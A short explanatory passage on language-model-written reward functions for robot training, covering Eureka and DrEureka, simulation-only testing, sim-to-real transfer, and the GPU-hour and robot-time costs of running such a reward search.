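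The Reward Design Agent was tested only in simulation. DrEureka, a 2024 successor to Eureka, prompted a language model to write rewards with safety in mind, trained a four-legged robot in simulation, and then ran the finished policy on a real one. During training, the generated code could still read the simulator's exact state.

Running the whole search on a real robot would be much harder. In simulation, the search took 20 to 40 hours of graphics-card time for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 hours for a humanoid task. If each candidate needed four hours of robot time, the 20 candidates for one tabletop task would take 80 hours.
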